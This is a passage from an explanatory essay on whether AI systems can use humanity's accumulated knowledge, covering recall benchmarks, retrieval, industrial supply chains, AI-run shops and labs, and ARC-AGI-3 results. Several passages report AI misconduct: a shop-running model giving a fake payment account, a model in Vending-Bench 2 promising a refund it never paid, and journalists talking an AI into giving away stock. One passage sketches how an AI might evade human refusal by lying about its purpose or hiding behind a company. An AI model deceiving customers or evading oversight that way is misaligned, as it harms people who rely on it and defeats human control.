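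Reversing the order of a fact lowers recall much less in newer models. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia passage, and 74 percent when the question reversed it. On multiple-choice questions, reversal made little difference or helped, so the models could pick out many correct answers that they failed to produce on their own.

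Many recent models can also "think", which means writing out intermediate text before they answer. This reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2. It helped with rare facts too, as these results for Gemini 3 Pro show:

| | Least visited fifth of pages | Most visited fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored (%) | 94.5 | 99.5 |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking (%) | 63.3 | 84.6 |
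| Stored facts recalled with thinking (%) | 83.4 | 95.9 |

Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as recalled only if a model correctly answered all four questions about it, two in each direction. The leading models failed this test on between a quarter and a third of the facts when they answered without thinking, and on 11 to 12 percent even with thinking. The newest models they tested, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, came out in late 2025. Companies have released stronger models since, so these figures may overstate the error rates of the best models of 2026.

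Other tests can give very different scores, depending on how their designers chose the questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only questions that models found difficult, so its scores do not measure the share of all Wikipedia facts a model can recall. Newer models do not always recall more. On the 1,000 questions of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which models answer without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the newer GPT-5.

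Even the imperfect scores are impressive for the inheritance reply, because no person could answer most questions about a random selection of Wikipedia pages from memory. The gaps matter more in work that depends on rare details, especially if the model answers confidently when it is wrong.

### Looking things up

People keep most of the knowledge they use outside their heads. A doctor checks the dose of an unfamiliar drug, and an engineer looks up the strength of a steel. Models can do something similar through retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents or the web and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. The model then answers from those passages by in-context learning, so its weights do not have to store the answer.

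Retrieving text helps most with the facts a model remembers worst. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy no longer fell for rare facts. A keyword search improved accuracy at every level of rarity, even though it did not always find the right paragraph. In Mallen and colleagues' test, a model with 2.7 billion weights that could search Wikipedia did better on the 4,000 least popular subjects than the much larger GPT-3 did from memory. Retrieval also removes the reversal curse for any fact it finds, since models can easily reverse a statement that is in their prompt.

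Retrieval can also make answers worse. On questions about popular subjects, large models sometimes answered correctly from memory but wrongly when given a misleading passage. Mallen and colleagues improved results by searching only for subjects obscure enough that the model was likely to need help, which also halved the cost of using GPT-3. If a search finds nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess may still do so.

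A more serious limitation is that someone, or the model itself, has to identify what to look for. The British scientists who visited laboratories with working lasers missed whatever they did not think to ask about. A model that has retained nothing about the dangers of manioc might write a recipe for the raw root without searching for a warning. But a model that has retained only the name of a technique may be able to search for the rest, if someone has described it. When the Polar Inuit lost the skill of building kayaks, remembering that kayaks existed did not help them, because they had no manual to consult.

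Broad knowledge in a model's weights helps it connect a problem in one field to a similar solved problem in another, and choose the right terms to search for in a searchable library. The library supplies exact numbers, rare details and anything published after training. A developer can leave many isolated facts to the library, but a model that kept only grammar and common words would do research poorly.

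A model with a search tool can read a newly scanned archive the day it goes online, without further training, but it cannot find sources that nobody has digitized, such as an unread clay tablet or a remedy passed on only by speech.

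## Culture stored in machines, institutions and supply chains

Earlier generations left roads, power stations, machine tools, firms and courts as well as books. Levy notes that cultural innovations very often involve artefacts and changes to the physical environment. A training corpus can only describe these things, so even a model with perfect recall and a complete library would have no factory.

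In *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2021*, the World Bank valued the world's produced capital (buildings, machinery, infrastructure and urban land) at about $360 trillion in 2018, or roughly $47,000 per person. It valued human capital, the expected future earnings of the world's workers, at about twice as much. Both figures depend on prices in a working economy, so they don't show what it would cost to rebuild everything from nothing.

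Laws and trust are even harder to value. Copying the text of a constitution does not reproduce the habit of obeying it. Argentina's 1853 constitution borrowed heavily from the US constitution, yet the army overthrew six Argentine governments between 1930 and 1976. The two texts were not identical and the countries differed in many other ways, but the example shows that a written constitution does not guarantee that it will be obeyed.

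### Pencils and toasters

In *I, Pencil* (1958), an essay written as a pencil's autobiography, Leonard Read claimed that no single person knew how to make a pencil. Loggers in California and Oregon cut the cedar with steel saws, and the steel came from ore. Miners in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) dug the graphite, and the factory mixed it with clay from Mississippi. Read counted millions of contributors, including the people who grew the loggers' coffee. Hardly any of them knew about the others or cared about pencils. They worked for pay, and no one directed the whole process.

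In "I, Pencil" (1958), Leonard Read argued that free markets work better than government direction, partly on the grounds that no single person knows how to make a pencil. His claim about knowledge is weaker now, because a language model can explain how mills dry cedar and how refiners clean graphite. But Read also mentions that the pencil factory contained $4 million in machinery and buildings, paid for out of earlier savings. A model that could explain every step would still need a factory like that to make pencils cheaply.

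In 2009 Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials. He copied a shop model that cost less than £5. An exact copy would have needed nearly 100 materials, so he settled for five: iron, copper, plastic, nickel and mica. Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* (2009) reported that the toaster took him nine months and cost £1,187.54, more than 200 times the shop price.

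He first tried to smelt iron by a fifteenth-century method, using a chimney pot, hair dryers and a leaf blower, but the metal shattered when he hammered it. He wrote on his website that he would probably have succeeded with more practice (quoted in Marketplace, 2009). Instead he found a 2001 patent on industrial smelting, consulted a professor at the Royal School of Mines and smelted his ore in microwave ovens. He went through three of them, according to Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience*.

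Thwaites lacked both skill and equipment, so his project can't show how much each lack held him back. Documents clearly helped, since he got usable iron after finding the patent. But he also needed a microwave oven, which only an industrial economy could have supplied. "We're all connected to each other, and to vast numbers of people now dead," he said in Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering*.

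### Knowledge spread over many people

*The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo et al., 2011) explains why production takes so many people. It uses César Hidalgo's term "personbyte" for the amount of knowledge that one person can hold. A product that needs 100 personbytes takes an organization of at least 100 people who know different things, or a network of organizations. A shirt factory, for example, needs electricity, clean water and transport. Its manager doesn't have to know how to provide them, but other organizations nearby must.

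Hausmann and colleagues think most of this productive knowledge is in people and the ways they work together, rather than in books or on the internet. In an interview with Thought Economics, Hidalgo gave the example of John Hughes, who took seven ships carrying equipment and more than 100 people to found an ironworks in the Russian Empire, on the site of what became Donetsk. Hughes planned to make only pig iron, one of the simplest iron products. Hidalgo also estimates that organizations forget 3 to 6 percent of what they know each month, or 31 to 52 percent a year, unless they keep practising.

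Nobody can count a country's personbytes directly, so researchers infer them from its exports. *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009) compares this to working out which Lego pieces a child has from the models the child builds. The calculation begins with a ratio:

revealed comparative advantage = (product's share of the country's exports) / (product's share of world trade)

In 2010 soybeans made up 7.8 percent of Brazil's exports but 0.35 percent of world trade, a ratio of about 22. A country counts as exporting a product competitively if this ratio is above 1. A country's diversity is the number of products it exports competitively, and a product's ubiquity is the number of countries that export it competitively.

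Neither number is enough alone. Few countries export raw diamonds, but this is because of geology, and diamond exporters such as Botswana and Sierra Leone export little else. Few countries export medical scanners either, but those that do also export many other things. The economic complexity index therefore defines two sets of scores in terms of each other:

country's score ∝ average score of the products it exports

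product's score ∝ average score of the countries that export it

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Giving every country and product the same score would satisfy both lines but would not distinguish between them, so the index uses the solution that captures the most variation after that one. In the 2024 figures reported by Chacua and Hartog (2026) in *Complexity*, Japan, Switzerland and Taiwan had the highest country scores, and machinery for making semiconductors ranked second among 1,229 products.

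Hausmann and colleagues found that the index accounted for about 78 percent of the variation in income among 128 countries, after allowing for natural resources. This fits the view that productive ability is valuable and hard to move. But the index can't show how much of that ability is knowledge, because a country without power stations or reliable courts will export little even if its engineers know a great deal. The index also leaves out services. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) adds that researchers have never properly connected the idea of combining capabilities to the index's mathematics.

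The personbyte, the most knowledge one person can hold, is a limit of human brains. A single language model contains some knowledge of metallurgy, contract law and logistics, and its owner can run thousands of copies. An AI might therefore need far fewer specialists for work that depends on written knowledge. It would still need machines or people for the physical work, as well as the knowledge specialists had never written down.

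### Moving a chip factory

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs, recently moved some of the world's most demanding production to a new site. It began with advantages that no reader of documents would have: the full records of a working process, thousands of experienced staff, plenty of money and the support of the American government, which later granted it up to $6.6 billion.

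A chip factory builds tiny circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away some of the material and add more. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps over several months. For the finest patterns, factories use extreme ultraviolet light, which a machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Each has about 100,000 parts, many of them from specialist suppliers.

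The share of working chips on a wafer is its yield. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the yield:

Y = e^(−AD)

Here A is the area of a chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. For a chip of one square centimetre, 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 90 percent, while 0.7 gives 50 percent. Invisible contamination can make a new fab fail commercially. Intel long required new fabs to copy a successful one, down to the plumbing, because its engineers could not always tell which differences would matter. The British scientists who tried to copy the TEA laser had the same difficulty.

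TSMC announced the Arizona project in May 2020 and started building in 2021. It installed the first equipment in December 2022, but in July 2023 it postponed production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers with the skills to install such equipment. It planned to bring in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Local building unions opposed the plan until the two sides reached an agreement that December. TSMC also sent about 600 American engineers to Taiwan for training that lasted a year or more. In August 2024 the New York Times reported that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

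Production started earlier than the revised plan had called for. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) dates mass production to the last quarter of 2024, four and a half years after the announcement, and reports a profit of about $514 million for 2025. In October 2024, Rick Cassidy, who led TSMC's American business, said the fab's yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, Bloomberg reported. TSMC did not publish the yields, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Still, customers are buying the chips, and the process clearly works in Arizona.

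TSMC had more trouble with the rules, supplies and services the fab depended on. In January 2025 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told an audience in Taiwan that the company had spent $35 million helping to draw up some 18,000 rules because local regulations did not cover such a plant. He also said it was cheaper to ship sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Arizona than to buy it in the United States. At first, TSMC had to send many finished wafers back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns them into usable components. In May 2026 the company was still worried about water, power and visas, and hoped its Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment would follow it to Arizona.

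The first Arizona fab took up to three years to build, but TSMC has cut its building time abroad to four or five quarters, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which relies on a Taiwanese newspaper. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that the second fab will start to receive equipment in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. Much of the early delay therefore came from building in a new place for the first time, and an AI with good records of the Arizona project might partly avoid it. The AI would still face the cost of building and equipping a leading-edge fab, which TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts at $25 billion to $35 billion.

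### AI systems that buy, hire and direct

Most newcomers to an economy never build anything like TSMC's Arizona fab, which the company needed to make chips there. An engineer who moves to a new city uses its roads, banks and power supply from the first day, and can order chips without knowing how to make one. An AI might do the same if it can manage money, suppliers and people well enough.

Anthropic tested this on a small scale in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, answered customers and found suppliers, including for unusual requests, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work for an hourly fee. But the model gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost, and told customers to pay into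 an account that did not exist. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, better records of stock and costs, and a second AI as manager. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. But journalists at the Wall Street Journal, who had their own version of the machine, persuaded the AI running it to give away its stock and buy a PlayStation. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The journalists were trying to make it fail, but real businesses also have to deal with people who try to get goods for free.

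Newer models do much better at a simulated version of the same job. Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test, gives a model $500 and a year to run a vending machine. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Opus 4.6 made some of its money by promising a refund it did not pay. A simulation has no courts or angry customers, so it can't show whether such a business would keep its suppliers' trust.

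In all these trials, people gave the model its starting money and a legal identity. Courts do not treat an AI as a person who can own property or sign a contract, so it has to act through a person or a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might allow software to control a company with no human members, but courts have not settled the question.

An AI system can also rely on other people's laboratories instead of having its own. In May 2025, FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco, reported that its AI system Robin had searched for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed experiments and analysed the results, while people did all the laboratory work. It suggested ripasudil, an existing eye drug, which had a promising effect on retinal cells in the laboratory, but this is far from showing that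 the drug helps patients.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which machines did most of the physical work too. GPT-5 designed ways to make proteins outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots tried them, and the model used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients. The best mixture made one test protein for $422 a gram, about 40 percent less than the earlier best of $698. Staff still prepared and loaded the chemicals, and the companies did not show that the saving would hold for other proteins.

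GPT-5 did not need its own laboratory equipment for this experiment, but it did need Ginkgo's building, robots and staff. The experiment also suited automation because robots could repeat the same kind of reaction thousands of times and measure each result quickly. A laboratory that had to build a new instrument for each experiment would gain much less from automation.

### Owning the stock and having access to it

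An AI would not have to own or rebuild civilization's machines and institutions to become powerful, though it might need access to them. Nvidia, for example, became one of the most valuable companies in the world by designing chips that TSMC makes, without owning a fab for advanced chips. Writers on both sides of the debate often confuse needing access with needing ownership.

Chip designers need access to factories, and others can withdraw it. The Chinese company Huawei designed some of the best phone chips in the world, and TSMC made them. In 2020 the United States changed its export rules so that factories using American equipment needed a licence to make Huawei's chips, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei still had its designs and engineers, but it took three years to return with an advanced phone chip, which a Chinese manufacturer made with an older generation of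 technology. Such restrictions are also hard to enforce. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC chip in one of Huawei's AI processors, apparently obtained through another company.

People could control an AI in the same way if they noticed what it was doing and agreed to refuse it. The AI could try to get around them by paying well, lying about its purpose or working through an ordinary-looking company. Access also matters separately from intelligence. Levy asks the reader to imagine our fate in the hands of a toddler, and suggests that a machine of very modest intelligence might be more dangerous than a superintelligent one if it had the right "effectors", meaning ways to act on the world.

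An AI trying to operate without any people would be in a harder position, because its hardware needs constant attention. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78 percent of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software restarted the run nearly every time, and only three cases needed significant manual work. But software can't replace a broken processor, and TSMC can't make a new one without its suppliers. To be completely independent, an AI would need robots or some other means to do the physical work in the whole supply chain, from mines and power stations to fabs. The claim about rebuilding is therefore much more convincing in this case.

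Yudkowsky doubts that the supply chain would have to look like ours. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, he imagines an AI that can design its own biological machinery and would use that machinery to build self-reproducing machines. Chollet objects that other parts of the system would then become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. He says this is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200.

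Bacteria show that compact, self-reproducing machinery is physically possible. Under good conditions, some can copy themselves in about 20 minutes from sugar and a few other simple chemicals. But no known organism makes anything like a computer chip or a power station, and Yudkowsky gives no estimate of how many experiments it would take to design one that did. Since he wrote in 2017, AI systems have become good at predicting the structures of most natural proteins and now help design new ones, but scientists still have to order DNA, grow cells and test many designs that fail.

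An AI on this path would also need existing laboratories for its early attempts. At that stage, companies that sell DNA could refuse suspicious orders, but they would lose this control once the machinery could copy itself.

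## Whether models can use the knowledge they have absorbed

A library may hold instructions for building a kayak, but someone has to find the right book, understand it and build the boat. Some scholars think a language model is a new kind of library, and that the person using the model is also the one using the knowledge. If they are right, training on human text gives civilization's knowledge to the people who use AI, and an AI acting on its own gains much less power from that training than the inheritance reply suggests.

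### Models as cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models cultural technologies. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from person to person, as writing, printing and sound recording did. On this view, people use a model to access what other people have written, as they use a library catalogue or a search engine.

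Gopnik and Shalizi set out this view in the journal *Science* with the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist James Evans. Their paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell et al., 2025), also compares models to markets and bureaucracies. A price summarizes a great deal of information about who wants a product and how hard it is to make, so a buyer doesn't need to know any of it. Such summaries leave things out, sometimes with terrible results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key numbers and paid little attention to the housing market. A model similarly summarizes human writing, and people can do things with it that they could not do with the original documents. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers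 who rated the model's responses.

Shalizi supports this with a statistical argument. In his terms, a prompt selects part of the probability distribution that a model learned in pretraining, and the model samples its output from that part. Because the model treats similar contexts alike, it can respond sensibly to a prompt that never appeared in the corpus. If a user tells it to act as an agent, it produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi thinks this is quite different from having beliefs, desires or intentions. He also denies that models reason or plan, and compares the fear that they will become uncontrollable to "nightmares about card catalogs going feral".

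In the talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) argues that generative AI is "mechanized/prosthetic tradition" because it retrieves and combines information by formula, and much of human culture also follows formulas, which people hand down as traditions. A formula here is any recurring pattern, such as the plot of a folk tale or the order of sections in a scientific paper. Singers of oral epics used stock phrases and scenes to compose long poems as they performed, and Farrell compares models to such storytelling traditions in Programmable Mutter's *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*. Formulas save effort for readers as well as writers. For example, a chemist knows where in a paper to look for the reagents used in an experiment.

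By following a formula, a model can write something that is neither copied nor true. In his slides, Shalizi describes one text as "all wrong about me" but "100% right about a lot of people like me".

Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that people have stored in shared forms. The alphabet is an example, since millions of people learn it who could never have invented it. Intellect in this sense is very close to cumulative culture. Shalizi thinks models give people access to intellect but have no intelligence of their own. He also thinks they reach only the part of intellect that is online, which excludes unwritten languages, secrets and really new ideas.

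Farrell and colleagues therefore expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. They expect hallucinations to persist, because they think models have no conception of truth, and they don't expect more data and computing power to turn models into agents. They concede that an artificial system could in principle explore the world, revise its beliefs and set itself new goals, since human brains do, but in 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from human ability.

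Farrell and colleagues consider talk of superintelligent agents misleading because it hides the people whose work a model draws on. People find it easier to think about characters than about large systems, so they treat a chatbot as a character, like Hercules in a story. Meanwhile, they neglect more immediate problems, such as the conflict between AI companies that want text cheaply and writers who want payment, or the risk that a technology that favours the most common patterns may make culture more uniform. Societies had to build institutions such as libel law and deposit insurance to limit the harm from printing and banking, and Farrell and colleagues want a similar effort for AI.

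Markets and states have no minds, but both have transformed societies, and Farrell and colleagues expect that models may do so too. Comparing models with them is therefore a poor reason to expect models to be weak. Farrell and colleagues' claim that models cannot deal with new situations without people matters more for the own-culture argument.

### Teapots and blickets

Gopnik and two colleagues at Berkeley, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, tested this claim on early chatbots in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They distinguished imitation from innovation, roughly the difference between social and individual learning, and predicted that models would be good at imitation and worse at innovation.

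One experiment tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models on two tasks. In the innovation task, they had to achieve a goal without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses but wouldn't help, a teapot, whose round base they could trace, or a stove. In the imitation task, they chose which of the same objects went best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The models received each question as text six times, with the options in a different order each time.

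| | Imitation task (%) | Innovation task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Random choice would score about 33 percent. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored far below that on the innovation task, so it must have been systematically choosing a wrong object, usually the associated one. This is what the library view predicts. But GPT-4 was only 9 points behind the children. The standard errors are 3.2 points for the children and 4.3 for GPT-4, and a rough calculation combines them as follows:

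√(3.2² + 4.3²) ≈ 5.4

The difference is less than twice this, so it could be due to chance. GPT-4's 20-point gap with adults is much harder to attribute to chance. In a single generation, OpenAI's models went from almost never finding the teapot to finding it most of the time. Yiu and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 did better because it had also trained on images or because of its training with human feedback.

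*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, did not include GPT-4 and described the models as "much less capable" than both adults and children. The researchers added GPT-4 for the published version, where they wrote only that models were less capable than humans.

The other experiment used a blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes a single blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes two together. The machine and the word are both invented, so participants can't rely on what they already know about machines. Four-year-olds played with a virtual detector, worked out its rule and used the right blocks to turn it on. The researchers then described the children's observations in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked which blocks were blickets.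 The models did not find the correct general rule. The paper doesn't report their scores, so it is unclear how badly they failed. Unlike the children, the models could not choose their own experiments. Some models also cited the researchers' earlier articles on blickets as the source of their answers, so the test was less new to them than its designers intended.

Later models did better, but unevenly. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let models run their own experiments with blickets. The models reliably found the rule when one object was enough to activate the machine, but often missed it when two were needed together, even when the evidence was just as good. Human adults have a similar bias, and the researchers suggest that the models may have inherited it from human text.

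### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a much harder test of whether an AI can find out how something unfamiliar works. François Chollet, the critic of the intelligence explosion, co-founded the foundation that designed it. The test is a set of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Later levels combine rules that the player discovered in earlier ones.

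The designers tried to exclude everything a player could have learned from culture. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and they don't use green to mean "go". They rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one at the first attempt, not that a typical person can solve them all.

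The score compares the number of actions that the AI took to complete a level, a, with a typical number for people who completed it, h:

level score = (h / a)²

The test caps the credit an AI can earn for using fewer actions than people. An AI that needed 100 actions where people need 10 would score 1 percent for the level, but the test stops an AI once it uses five times as many actions as people typically need, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4 percent. Incomplete levels score zero, and later levels count for more. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent overall, which means it left most levels unfinished.

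This looked like strong support for the library view. The paper argues that even models that reason at length before answering work well only in fields their training covered, and only if they can check their answers exactly. It calls this strange, since people can reason about things they know nothing about.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the same private set of games, under the conditions that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. With different software for managing its memory, it scored 99.9 percent. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a version of Astra with this software used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels. The foundation had wrongly expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

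In its notes, Astra recorded each game as symbols and rules, in a shorthand it invented as it played. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes listed the moves it planned to make, in order. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat, one to predict where the patrols would go, and one to check those predictions against what happened on the screen.

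The designers had kept culture out of the games, but Astra drew on it to play them. Coordinates, algebraic notation and methods for searching a maze are human inventions that a model can learn about from textbooks. But no textbook described these games, so Astra had to work out which inventions would help and adapt them. A library leaves its readers to choose which earlier thinker or tradition to follow. DeLong, who largely agrees with Shalizi, remarks that this choice is often the hardest part of a problem and that models have an advantage in making it.

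One alternative explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that developers could do this, and says that something like it probably happened with the earlier ARC puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour code for those puzzles without being told it. Outsiders can't see Astra's training data. ARC Prize made the private games quite different from the public ones, which limits how much such practice would help, but Astra may still have been more like an experienced player of puzzle games than a beginner.

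### The dispute about memory

The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 percent comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can see and remember. ARC Prize at first wanted to give models as little help as possible, because it had found that a harness designed by people who knew some of the games could supply the strategy. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but still scored 0 on another, so the first result mostly measured the designers' knowledge.

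GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, had scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness was making its models forget. It explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could still see its recent moves and short notes but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves as the record grew. After OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarize old material when space ran out, Sol's score on the public games, which are easier, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

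OpenAI's objection is reasonable, though the company has an interest in higher scores. The people who tested the games could remember their earlier thinking, and they would probably have played badly if they had forgotten it after each move. Letting a model keep its reasoning also gives it no new information about the game, unlike giving it a strategy written by a person who has already seen the game. ARC Prize replies that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. It now publishes two scores, one for its Standard harness and one for a Provider Adapter, which uses each company's own method of managing memory.

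Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models used different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected its own earlier coverage on this point. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. TNW also points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's memory method even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", which suggests that remembering the game mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

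Even Astra's lower score is probably better than an average person's. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games, and Astra scored 62.7 percent on harder ones. But Astra was much more expensive. Its 99.9 percent run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the private set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

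The choice between the two scores matters little for the library view, because with either harness a model learned the rules of games that nobody had explained to it, planned its moves and corrected its mistakes. Farrell and colleagues predicted that models would be least accurate in entirely new situations. That prediction fitted the evidence well in 2023 and even in March 2026, but it no longer does, at least for small games with fixed rules.

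### What is fact and what is a choice of words

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list prepared in advance. Most philosophers agree that such a machine would not be intelligent, however good its replies. Millière and Buckner suggest assuming at first that a language model is this kind of machine, then looking for evidence against it. Whether the model does more than look things up is then a factual question, because a machine that only looked things up would fail whenever the list had no entry.

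The games are strong evidence that models are not look-up machines, but Shalizi never claimed they were, and he accepts that they write things they could not have memorized. In his talk, he claims that models often learn shortcuts that work very badly on material unlike their training data. He connects this with a mathematical property of transformers, which choose each token from a limited stretch of earlier text and so can learn some patterns only approximately. But every real computer has limited memory, and Astra still kept track of a game for hundreds of moves. Researchers have to test how far the shortcuts work, and the answer has changed from year to year.

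The statistical argument also applies best to pretraining. Shalizi notes that developers can train a model towards a distribution other than that of human text, and that training with human feedback does this to some extent. Reinforcement learning that rewards success at a task goes further, because it makes a successful action more likely even if few people have written anything like it.

Whether Astra "really" plans is partly a choice of words. Someone could reserve the word for creatures with purposes of their own, and say that Astra produces the text a planner would have written. Under either description, the maze gets solved when software carries out the commands in that text. The same is true of the models that ran a shop and designed experiments for a robotic laboratory. The own-culture argument is about how much an AI could do in the world, so it depends on whether the AI's plans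 work. Whether the AI has experiences or desires is a separate question, which we can't settle from a game score.

Terminology can also make the disagreement look larger than it is. The literary scholar Ted Underwood describes cultural technologies as "transmitting and enacting patterns of behavior". Printed books transmit these patterns, but people have to enact them. If a cultural technology can enact them itself, someone could accept Gopnik's term "cultural technology" for AI systems and still expect them to act with considerable independence.

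Several parts of the view don't depend on whether models can act. An AI that plans well still lacks knowledge that nobody recorded, and it may base its plans on a false belief that was common in its training data. If AI systems act competently, more people will rely on them, which makes the questions of who profits from the writing and whether cultures become more alike more urgent.

Gopnik's claim about innovation also still holds in part. Farrell and colleagues say the ability to design new goals is one of the things that distinguish people from their technologies. In ARC-AGI-3 the model has to work out what counts as winning, but it is instructed to win, and a designer has decided what a win is. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra generally intelligent, partly because the games are narrow. Their rules never change by chance, and each level has a definite end. By contrast, when Jens Reimer began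 trying to steady his kayak, he had to decide for himself that it could be better, and nobody could tell him whether a solution existed.

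## Whether imitating human text can produce better than human performance

A language model trained only to predict human writing can do better than any one of its sources, though how much better depends on the sources. It can therefore add to the knowledge it inherits from civilization without another kind of training, such as reinforcement learning.

### The argument for a ceiling

Pretraining lowers the loss by matching a model's probabilities to how often people write each continuation. Suppose 60 percent of the people who answer a question get it right, and the other 40 percent all make the same mistake. The loss is lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent and the mistake 40 percent. A model that samples its answers from those probabilities will be wrong as often as the people were. A larger model trained on more data would only imitate them more exactly,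 including their errors.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. They imagine a number of experts, k, who all answer the same questions and receive a score for their answers. On each question, a perfect imitator is equally likely to answer as any of the experts would, so its average score is the average of theirs:

R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

A model that imitates the average of several experts can't beat the best of them, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. But this proof assumes that software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, that every expert contributes equally on every question, and that the experts have covered every question the model will face. If any of these assumptions is false, the model may beat the best expert.

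### Averaging out errors

Developers can change how software picks from a model's probabilities by adjusting a setting called the temperature, τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new probability of option i = p_i^(1/τ) / Σ p_j^(1/τ)

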